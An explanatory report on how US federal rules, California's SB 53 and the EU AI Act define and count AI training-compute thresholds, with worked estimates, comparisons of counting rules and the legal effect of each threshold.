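# How US, EU and California law set and count AI training-compute thresholds, and whether one registry could reconcile them

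## What training compute is and how it is measured

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since October 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have used it to decide which models carry special legal duties. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models above 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). California's SB 53, a law on developers of the most advanced models, uses the same figure. The EU AI Act's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25, and has a different legal effect. A company could report one number to all these authorities, or to a single international registry, only if their rules gave the same count for the same model.

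### Operations and operations per second

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Computers usually store numbers with a fractional part in a format called floating point, so an operation on such numbers is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. An operation on whole numbers is an integer operation. Training consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, which means repeatedly multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running sum. Some software counts each multiply-and-add pair as one operation. The guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, from the research group Epoch AI, counts it as two because chip makers do so when they quote speeds.

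Chip speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s), which is easy to confuse with FLOP, the total number of operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. Nvidia's A100 chip has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second in the number format usually used for training. At that speed, it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week and take roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25.

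### Where the operations go

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer runs a forward pass, which produces a prediction, and then a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the error.

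Pre-training is the large first run, on trillions of tokens of varied text, that gives a model its general abilities. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, selected set of examples, such as good answers to questions, and has usually taken little compute by comparison. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that one round of fine-tuning for Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 operations, around 1% of pre-training, though some of the inputs to that estimate were guesses.

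In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Generating the attempts can take more compute than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and about 500 times fewer to learn from it. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of its budget for the language model DeepSeek-R1 on training after pre-training. Erben and colleagues admitted that a year earlier they would probably not have predicted such a large share. This figure comes from one early-2025 model, so it is a poor guide to the share today.

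Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text, images or code produced by a model. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. This takes compute to train the teacher, generate its outputs, and train the student. Counting only the student's training can make a capable model appear to have required very little compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that published estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run. The AI Act, however, requires a cumulative total, and in July 2025 the Commission issued a list of what to count toward it.

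### Counting from the hardware

One standard estimate starts from the chips. In the notation of the European Commission (2025), whose guidelines to developers include it,

C = N × L × H × U

where C is training compute, N the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation, meaning the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on average. Take 20,000 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the Commission's figure for Nvidia's H100, running for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so

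C = 20,000 × 7,776,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25.

Utilisation is the uncertain number in this calculation. Chips are idle much of the time while they wait for data from memory or other chips, or for an earlier calculation to finish. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the current notes on how the group fills its database, gives 30–50% as typical of large training runs. Erben and colleagues give 20–60%, and across that range the example's total runs from 3.1 × 10^25 to 9.2 × 10^25.

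Peak speed also depends on numerical precision. A computer can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits (binary digits), and each halving makes the number coarser and roughly doubles how many operations the chip can perform per second. An H100 reaches 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion with 8-bit ones. Its data sheet lists 3,958 trillion for 8-bit work, but that figure assumes a shortcut for skipping zeros that training generally does not use. Jack Clark complained in his March 2024 post *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that the data sheet does not contain enough information to tell you this. Applying the printed figure to a 16-bit run would overstate training compute fourfold.

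The table shows how far these choices move the example of 20,000 chips.

| Number format and utilisation | Total after 90 days | Days to reach 10^25 | Days to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 30% | 4.6 × 10^25 | 20 | 195 |
| 16-bit, 40% | 6.2 × 10^25 | 15 | 146 |
| 16-bit, 50% | 7.7 × 10^25 | 12 | 117 |
| 8-bit, 40% | 1.2 × 10^26 | 7 | 73 |

The same machines, running for the same 90 days, stay below 10^26 operations with 16-bit numbers but exceed it with 8-bit numbers. The Commission and Epoch AI both count an 8-bit operation as a full operation. There is some reason to count the formats equally. Erben and colleagues report that, for the same number of operations, a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic is only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit, so a developer who switches to a faster format gets more training out of the same chips.

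Executive Order 14110 and SB 53 count "integer or floating-point operations", while the AI Act mentions only floating-point operations. Read literally, the EU total leaves out any training done with integer arithmetic. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) advised the EU to write "operations" instead, to match the American text and allow for changes in technique. The gap had little practical effect at the time because most training used floating-point numbers.

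### Counting from the architecture

The other standard estimate ignores the chips and counts the arithmetic that the model's design requires. In a forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because at each layer of the network the computer has to work out both how the error depends on that layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's input, so that the correction can travel further back. Each calculation costs about as much as a forward pass. Two operations plus four gives

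C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens therefore needs

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25.

D counts a token each time it is used in training. One model in the Commission's examples was trained with 164 passes over a set of 61 billion tokens, so D is about 10 trillion tokens.

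The formula fits a dense transformer, the standard language model design, which uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion per token, its total would fall to 7.2 × 10^24, below even the EU threshold, and counting all its parameters would overstate its compute tenfold. The formula also leaves out most of the compute used for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in a text. That compute grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 405B, this omission made little difference. Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10^25 from the simple formula with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count.

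Generating text requires only forward passes, so it takes about 2 × P operations per token. The 400-billion-parameter model would use 8 × 10^23 operations to write a trillion tokens of synthetic data, about 1% of its own training total. But developers often discard most of the output. If a developer keeps one answer in ten, generation takes 20 × P operations per token kept, more than three times the 6 × P needed to train a model of the same size on that token. Whether a law counts generation, and whether it includes the discarded answers, can therefore matter more than its rules on fine-tuning.

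### Why the two estimates disagree

If both worked examples described the same run, the architecture method would give 7.2 × 10^25 and the hardware method 6.2 × 10^25. The two estimates would match if utilisation were 47% instead of 40%. Gaps of this size are normal. Erben and colleagues compared the methods on 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Epoch AI had earlier checked a few models and found no gap above a factor of 1.7.

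Part of the gap comes from errors about utilisation, but the methods also cover different things. A hardware count covers everything the chips did, including side calculations that the formula omits. It misses work done on other companies' machines, such as generating synthetic data that a developer buys from an outside model. The formula can also be inaccurate for unusual model designs. Erben and colleagues discuss BitNet, which replaces most multiplications with additions on very low-precision numbers, and suggest that the formula's multiplier could drop from 6 to about 0.16. However, they derive that figure from energy savings, which don't directly measure the number of operations.

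Epoch AI prefers the architecture method when it has the details, because that method doesn't require estimating utilisation. Erben and colleagues lean towards the hardware method for regulators, because companies guard their designs and data more closely than their chip counts. They would still have developers report both estimates and take the geometric mean, which is 6.7 × 10^25 in the example. However, hardware records cannot separate two processes that share a chip, so if a law excludes one stage of training, a developer may have to use the architecture method to subtract that stage.

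Outsiders' estimates have much wider margins of error because developers seldom publish their totals. Epoch AI grades its estimates, and even the best grade, "confident", allows for an error of a factor of three in either direction. A confident estimate of 5 × 10^25 therefore has a range of 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26, which is entirely above the EU threshold but extends both below and above the American one. The lowest grade allows for a factor of 31. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 as an example of this grade, because its estimate relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and training time.

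### Why lawmakers chose compute

A law that targets the most capable models before their release needs a measure that is available by then. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, because it plans the model's size, its data and the length of the run before renting or occupying tens of thousands of chips. Test scores are available only after training. Heim adds that compute is hard to game, because a developer who cuts it to escape a rule will generally get a weaker model, and that a cloud provider could check it without seeing the model's design.

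The main argument for compute thresholds is that training compute is linked to capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which a model's prediction errors shrink as training compute grows. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early models in the development of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when performance jumped. The paper therefore treats a threshold as a filter that selects models for closer examination. The link between compute and capability has also weakened as developers have found other ways to improve models.

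Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so compute thresholds keep universities and small firms out of scope. In March 2024, Clark estimated the cost of reaching each threshold, assuming H100 chips, 8-bit numbers, 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. On those assumptions, 10^26 operations would take 34.7 million chip-hours, or $69 million. Clark then added 50% for bugs and failed attempts, bringing the estimates to about $104 million for 10^26 and $10.4 million for 10^25. Both estimates would double with 16-bit numbers, and neither includes salaries or the experiments that precede a final run.

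These prices are out of date. Erben and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that performance per dollar improves by around 30% a year. If that pace has held, the same runs would cost roughly half as much in December 2026, about $5 million and $50 million. This is an extrapolation, and chip rental prices can rise during a shortage even as chips improve. On Clark's assumptions, each extra dollar per chip-hour adds about $52 million to the price of 10^26 operations.

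### Trigger, presumption and criterion

The same compute total can have different legal effects in different laws. Executive Order 14110 and SB 53 use a fixed threshold, so a model meets the definition if its training compute exceeds 10^26 operations, regardless of its capabilities. For a model close to the threshold, the outcome of a dispute over utilisation or synthetic data could therefore determine whether the law applies.

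The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, but the provider may try to rebut this presumption. The rebuttal has to rest on what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. A developer slightly over the threshold could therefore either recount its operations or argue that the model lacks such capabilities.

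The AI Act also makes compute one of several factors the Commission weighs when deciding whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk. *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general-purpose AI obligations* (2025), by the law firm Paul, Weiss, lists training compute among these factors, along with the number of parameters, the size of the data set and the kinds of input and output a model handles. This route has no fixed compute cutoff, so the Commission can designate a model even if its developer stops training at 9 × 10^24 operations.

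## The US federal reporting duty at 10^26 operations, 2023 to 2025

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required some companies to send the federal government information about their AI models, based on training compute, but did not require them to get permission to train or release a model. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose the reporting duty under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President demand information from companies to assess whether US industry can support national defence.

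### The order's interim thresholds

The Federal Register's text of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) lists three thresholds in section 4.2(b):

- For AI models in general, more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training.
- For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the sequences of genes or proteins, more than 10^23 integer or floating-point operations in training.
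- For computing clusters, a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI, with the machines in a single data centre and connected at more than 100 gigabits per second.

These conditions were interim. The order required Commerce to consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, then set its own conditions and update them regularly. California later copied the 10^26 threshold in SB 53.

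The cluster threshold was based on computing speed, so it applied even if the owner had not yet trained anything on the cluster. A cluster exactly at the threshold would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at peak speed, or 29 days at 40% utilisation. The order did not specify a number format, so such a cluster would contain about 101,000 H100 chips if the owner counted 16-bit operations, but only about 51,000 if the owner counted 8-bit operations. A developer could train a reportable model on a cluster too small to report, such as the 20,000 chips running at 8-bit precision in the earlier example.

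The reporting duty covered companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". Section 3(k) of the order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters, is trained on broad data, generally uses self-supervision (learning from data without human labels) and works in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still meets the definition if its developer has added safeguards against such uses.

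This definition and the thresholds did not always cover the same models. Section 4.2(b) applied the interim duty to "any model" above the relevant number of operations, without mentioning capabilities or parameters. A protein model with 5 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens would use about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, which is above the biological threshold, but it would be too small to count as a dual-use foundation model. The order did not explain which provision should prevail. The difference mattered less for large language models, because any model above 10^26 operations would almost certainly have had tens of billions of parameters.

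Companies had to report their current and planned training, who owned and held the model weights (the trained parameters), and how they protected the training and weights from attack or theft. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. Until the government issued testing guidance, they had to share any results they already had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Owners of large clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

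The order also used 10^26 in a separate provision on cloud computing. It directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring US cloud providers to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. In the interim, a model qualified only if it needed more than 10^26 operations and its developer trained it on a cluster that met the speed and networking conditions. This provision relied on the President's national emergency powers instead of the Defense Production Act.

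The order defines an operation as any mathematical operation "or assignment" involving floating-point numbers or integers. An assignment stores a value, so on a literal reading a computer that multiplies two numbers, adds a third and stores the result has performed three operations instead of the usual two. The order does not define training, and it leaves open whether fine-tuning counts and whether a developer should include the compute used to produce synthetic data.

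### The 2024 proposal for quarterly reports

On 11 September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have required companies to notify it each quarter if they were carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. Notices would have been due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. The April notice would have covered plans up to 15 October, so a run planned for September would have appeared in both the April and July notices before it began.

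The notice could be a short email identifying the activity. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions would cover the topics in the executive order, along with any other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. After reporting an activity, a company would have to file in each of the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing new to report.

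BIS's proposed regulation kept the 10^26 figure but applied it to "any AI model training run", so a company would have had to report a run above the threshold even if the model did not meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model. BIS planned to handle biological models, with their 10^23 threshold, in a separate survey.

For clusters, BIS raised the networking speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre. It also specified that owners should calculate peak speed "without sparsity", which excludes the zero-skipping shortcut that inflates the figure on Nvidia's data sheet. An owner using the inflated figure would conclude that about 25,000 H100s could reach 10^20 operations per second, instead of about 51,000. BIS still did not specify a number format.

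BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters at the time, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It expected new respondents to spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the survey.

### What the proposal would have counted

The proposal defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", including both pre-training and fine-tuning. It gave reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, as an example of fine-tuning. It also settled the question about assignments by counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, even when the computer stored the result.

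The definition did not settle how to treat successive runs on one model. Suppose a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The executive order would most naturally have covered this model, because it referred to the computing power used to train a *model*. The proposal referred to a training *run*, so the developer would have had to report the two stages only if they counted as one run, since neither exceeded the threshold alone. BIS gave no test for when one run ended and another began, so a company that paused for a few weeks between stages could have argued for either reading.

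A focus on runs has some advantages. It would have covered a run above 10^26 operations even if the developer abandoned the model, and the government would have learned about the run in advance. It would also have been simpler for companies that further train other developers' models, known as downstream modifiers. On the most natural reading, such a company would count only its own training, whereas a threshold for the whole model raises the question of whether the company must also count the original developer's operations.

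BIS did not mention synthetic data. A model that generates training text for another model is not itself learning, so the definition of training probably excluded the compute used to generate that text. It probably also excluded the compute used to train the generating model, since that training was for a different model. A developer could therefore have distilled a capable model from a much larger one and counted only the operations used to train the smaller model. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. Producing attempts is part of how the model learns, which is a good reason to count the compute used to produce them, but BIS did not address whether to do so.

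### Revocation and the evidence of reports

BIS never finalised the proposal. The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and the AGORA database of AI laws and policies still listed the proposal as unfinished in November (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports but did not amend the Defense Production Act. Commerce had not replaced the interim thresholds, so they applied for the almost 15 months the order was in force.

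According to the Federal Register notice, BIS sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. BIS stated that it had collected information through the survey. Under the proposal, companies that had answered completely would not have had to repeat their answers in their quarterly reports.

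The notice does not give the number or names of the companies that replied, or the models they described. The Defense Production Act prohibits the government from publishing such answers unless the President decides that withholding them would harm national defence. BIS noted in September 2024 that the 10^26 threshold was higher than the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use". The answers therefore probably dealt more with planned models, computing clusters and security than with finished models above the threshold. There is no public evidence that any company reported a completed 10^26 run under the order.

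### The 2025 export rule on model weights

Five days before the revocation, BIS published a separate regulation that also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), often called the AI Diffusion Rule, restricted exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of model weights. BIS issued it under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so the revocation of Executive Order 14110 did not cancel it.

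The rule added entry 4E091 to the US list of controlled exports. The entry covered the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations, unless the developer had published them. Companies would need a licence to send these weights to any country, and BIS would normally refuse a licence for countries outside a group of close allies. Companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories could use an exception if they met security conditions. The rule also covered weights produced abroad on chips subject to US export controls.

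BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures if they became available. It chose 10^26 operations because models below that level were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controls on them would have been ineffective. Government experts expected the next generation of models, trained with about 10^26 operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

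This time BIS included detailed counting rules. Developers had to add up the operations used in pre-training and any later training, including fine-tuning, but could leave out data collection and curation. The count depended on the model's mathematics, regardless of hardware. BIS's worked example, a single-layer model, gives the same formula as the architecture method.

If more than 10% of a model's training operations involved unpublished synthetic data generated by a single other model, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. Different versions of the same model counted as one model.

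A student model might take 6 × 10^25 operations to train, partly on unpublished text from a teacher model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train and 10^24 to generate the text. If that text accounts for 20% of the student's training and the teacher's weights are secret, the total is 1.11 × 10^26, and the export control applies. If the teacher's weights are public, the total is only 6.1 × 10^25. If the text accounts for just 9% of the training, the developer counts only the student's own 6 × 10^25, so a small change in the data mix could nearly double the official total when the teacher's weights are secret.

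BIS also limited how far back developers had to count. If several secret models together supplied the data for more than 10% of training, developers had to add the training operations of only the model that had used the most. They counted each operation only once, even if two of the secret models descended from the same earlier model. The notes do not explain whether to include generated answers that the developer discarded, or how a company that bought synthetic data should find out the training compute of a competitor's secret model.

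The table compares how the three federal texts treated these questions.

| Question | Executive Order 14110 | 2024 reporting proposal | 2025 export rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must reach the threshold? | A model | A training run | A model with unpublished weights |
| Does fine-tuning count? | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Are successive runs added together? | Probably | Not stated | Yes |
| Does generating synthetic data count? | Not stated | Probably not | Yes, above the 10% limit |
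| Does training the teacher count? | Not stated | Probably not | Yes, above the 10% limit, if its weights are unpublished |

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Under the export rule, a company could train such a model further and keep the result private without making it subject to the control, as long as the extra training stayed within a limit. The regulation set this limit at the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25% of a reference figure, although BIS's introduction to the rule gave the fixed number as 2 × 10^25.

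The effective threshold could also rise without a new regulation. A closed-weight model was exempt if its developer had used fewer operations than the best published methods would need to match the most capable open-weight model. BIS reasoned that nobody would have an incentive to steal a closed-weight model when a better one was free to download. It knew of no open-weight model above 10^26 operations at the time, so the exemption could not raise the threshold until one appeared. To apply the exemption, the government would have had to compare models on benchmarks and estimate the compute needed to match the best open-weight one, which is harder than checking a fixed number.

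### How the export rule ended

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply with its main provisions until 15 May. On 13 May, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule, and it did not enforce the requirements in the meantime, so the licence requirement for model weights never operated in practice.

The formal repeal took another 18 months. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the announcement had only begun the repeal process and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO also found that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress, according to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News'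 *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule through a regulation that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes new controls on chips and on remote access to them, but does not mention a replacement threshold for model weights.

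## The EU AI Act's 10^25 presumption and its power to designate models, 2023 to 2024

The EU AI Act regulates models for their capabilities or reach and uses training compute as evidence of capability, whereas the US federal thresholds were fixed numbers of operations. The European Parliament and the EU's member states reached political agreement on the Act in December 2023, about six weeks after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules on general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025.

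A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks competently, and companies can build it into many products. Its provider is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and supplies it on the EU market under its own name. All providers need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Providers of models "with systemic risk", the Act's top tier, must also test those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and hardware from theft and attack. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

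### How a model enters the top tier

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out two conditions, of which a model needs to meet only one. Article 51(1)(a) covers models with high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51(1)(b) covers models that the Commission decides have equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. Under Article 51(2), the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations.

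The standard for "high-impact" capabilities rises as the most advanced models improve, but the 10^25 threshold stays the same. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that "high-impact" does not mean a fixed level of capability. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations might match the best models one year and be far behind them two years later, but the presumption would apply in both years.

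Article 51(1)(a) is also broader than the presumption. Read literally, it covers a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations if it performs as well as the best models. However, the article calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" to evaluate capabilities, and as of July 2026 it still did not specify any. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre coordinated a pool of experts who worked on methods for classifying models.

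Until such methods become law, the European Commission does not expect providers of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP to notify it or carry out the top-tier duties unless it has designated their model. The main exception is a company that substantially retrains another provider's systemic-risk model.

### The choice of 10^25

The Act's recitals, or introductory explanations, give reasons for using compute. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, compute was one of the relevant approximations of capability when the Act entered into force. The recital calls for an "initial threshold", to be adjusted as technology changes and supplemented with benchmarks. It does not explain why negotiators chose 10^25 in December 2023 instead of a nearby figure or the American 10^26.

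The European Commission later explained in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were developing at the time. It also said that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros, which is roughly consistent with Clark's March 2024 estimate of about $21 million with 16-bit numbers.

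The EU therefore seems to have wanted a threshold that the leading models had already reached. The American threshold was further ahead of the technology. According to BIS, virtually no model in use had reached it by September 2024. The tenfold difference probably reflects these different aims more than any disagreement about how much compute makes a model dangerous.

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which is legislation that it adopts itself but that the Parliament or the member states can block. Article 51(3) requires it to amend the threshold and add benchmarks "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. Article 52 similarly lets it update the criteria for designating models.

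The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. That text includes the changes made by the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 regulation that amended other parts of the Act. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* identifies the omnibus as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The Commission's online edition labels the passages the omnibus added or amended, and Articles 51 and 52 have no such labels.

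### Notification before training

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, after a model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a) or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. For a planned run, this is usually known before the model meets the condition, because the Commission expects developers to estimate cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two weeks begin at that point.

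In the earlier example of 20,000 chips, the 16-bit run passes 10^25 operations on about day 15. But the developer would know the planned total before the first day, so the notification could be due before training began.

A developer planning to use 9 × 10^24 operations would not have to notify the Commission at first, but would have to keep monitoring its total, even after release. If it later decided to add 2 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25, it would have two weeks from that decision to notify the Commission.

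The notification must state the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it, including any approximations. The EU sets no regular reporting schedule, unlike the quarterly reports BIS proposed, and one notification per model is normally enough.

These notifications give the Commission a confidential record of training-compute totals. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, subject to protection of trade secrets. The list does not have to show each model's training compute.

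### Contesting the presumption

A provider whose model exceeds the 10^25 threshold can argue in its notification that the model exceptionally does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The most direct argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's guidelines place the burden of proof on the provider and require arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption.

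The evidence should include benchmark results. If the model does not exist yet, the provider can forecast them, for example by extrapolating from smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capability, such as the model's architecture, its training data and the tools it will use. The Commission then compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. Other things being equal, the provider of a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has a better chance of rebutting the presumption than the provider of one trained with 8 × 10^25.

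Early notification makes this harder, because a provider may have to argue about a model it has not yet trained. The European Commission says it may consider information it receives after the notification, and that its decision may set conditions for a future reassessment.

A provider can also argue that its model presents no systemic risk despite having high-impact capabilities, but it cannot rely on existing or planned safeguards to do so. For example, if a model has the knowledge to help someone make a biological weapon but has been trained to refuse such requests, the Commission still treats it as presenting the risk. The refusals help the provider meet its duty to reduce that risk. Executive Order 14110 treated safeguards similarly in its definition of dual-use foundation models.

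Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, let it see the file and give it a chance to respond. The duties continue in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

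The guidelines set out how the Commission intends to apply the Act, but they do not bind providers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it could decide that a provider needs less evidence than the Commission demands.

### Designation under Annex XIII

The Commission can designate a model at any level of compute, provided that it is a general-purpose model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* page reproduces the seven criteria that the Commission must take into account:

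- The number of parameters.
- The quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens.
- Training compute, measured in operations or inferred from the cost, duration or energy use of training.
- The types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each.
- Benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use.
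- Its impact on the EU market due to its reach. The Act presumes a high impact once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU.
- The number of registered end users.

The presumption about business users concerns only one of these criteria. When a model reaches 10,000 business users, its provider does not have to notify the Commission, and the model does not enter the top tier automatically. The Commission still has to assess the model overall and decide whether to designate it. The annex sets no threshold for the number of end users.

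The reference to biological sequences addresses some of the same concerns as the US threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. But a model that can only analyse proteins would probably not count as general-purpose in the EU, however much compute its developer used to train it. The US order could therefore have required a report on a model that the Commission had no power to designate.

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel of independent experts, but an alert does not oblige it to do so. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* page describes the alerts as an addition to the AI Office's own monitoring.

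For a model below 10^25, the burden of proof shifts to the Commission. The model enters the tier only if the Commission concludes that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of high-impact models. The Commission can separately designate a model that already met the condition in Article 51(1)(a) but whose provider failed to notify the Commission.

| Route into the tier | When the duties begin | When the provider can contest its status |
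|---|---|---|
| Presumption above 10^25 | When the model crosses the threshold | With the notification |
| Designation under Annex XIII | When the Commission informs the provider | From six months after the decision |
| Designation after a missed notification | When the model met the condition, which may be long before the decision | Article 52 provides no reassessment procedure |

A provider that asks the Commission to reassess an Annex XIII designation must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must consider the request but can decline to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

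Article 52 gives no equivalent right to providers whose models entered the tier through the presumption. If newer models overtake such a model, its provider has no explicit procedure for asking the Commission to remove it from the tier, apart from any conditions the Commission set in its original decision. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act.

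### Evidence of designations

The European Commission has been able to designate models since 2 August 2025, a year before it could impose fines, but there is no official evidence that it has done so. Its FAQ, as of April 2026, described designation as a power and named no designated model. One unofficial web page describes a designation decision in May 2026, but no known official source confirms it, so the claim is too weak to rely on.

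The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, a category based on the size of a service's audience (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). This decision does not place the models behind ChatGPT in the top tier of the AI Act, which is a separate law.

Models above 10^25 enter the tier without a decision, so it may contain models even though no designation has been confirmed. The AI Office has begun using its enforcement powers. It sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

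### Models that companies keep in-house

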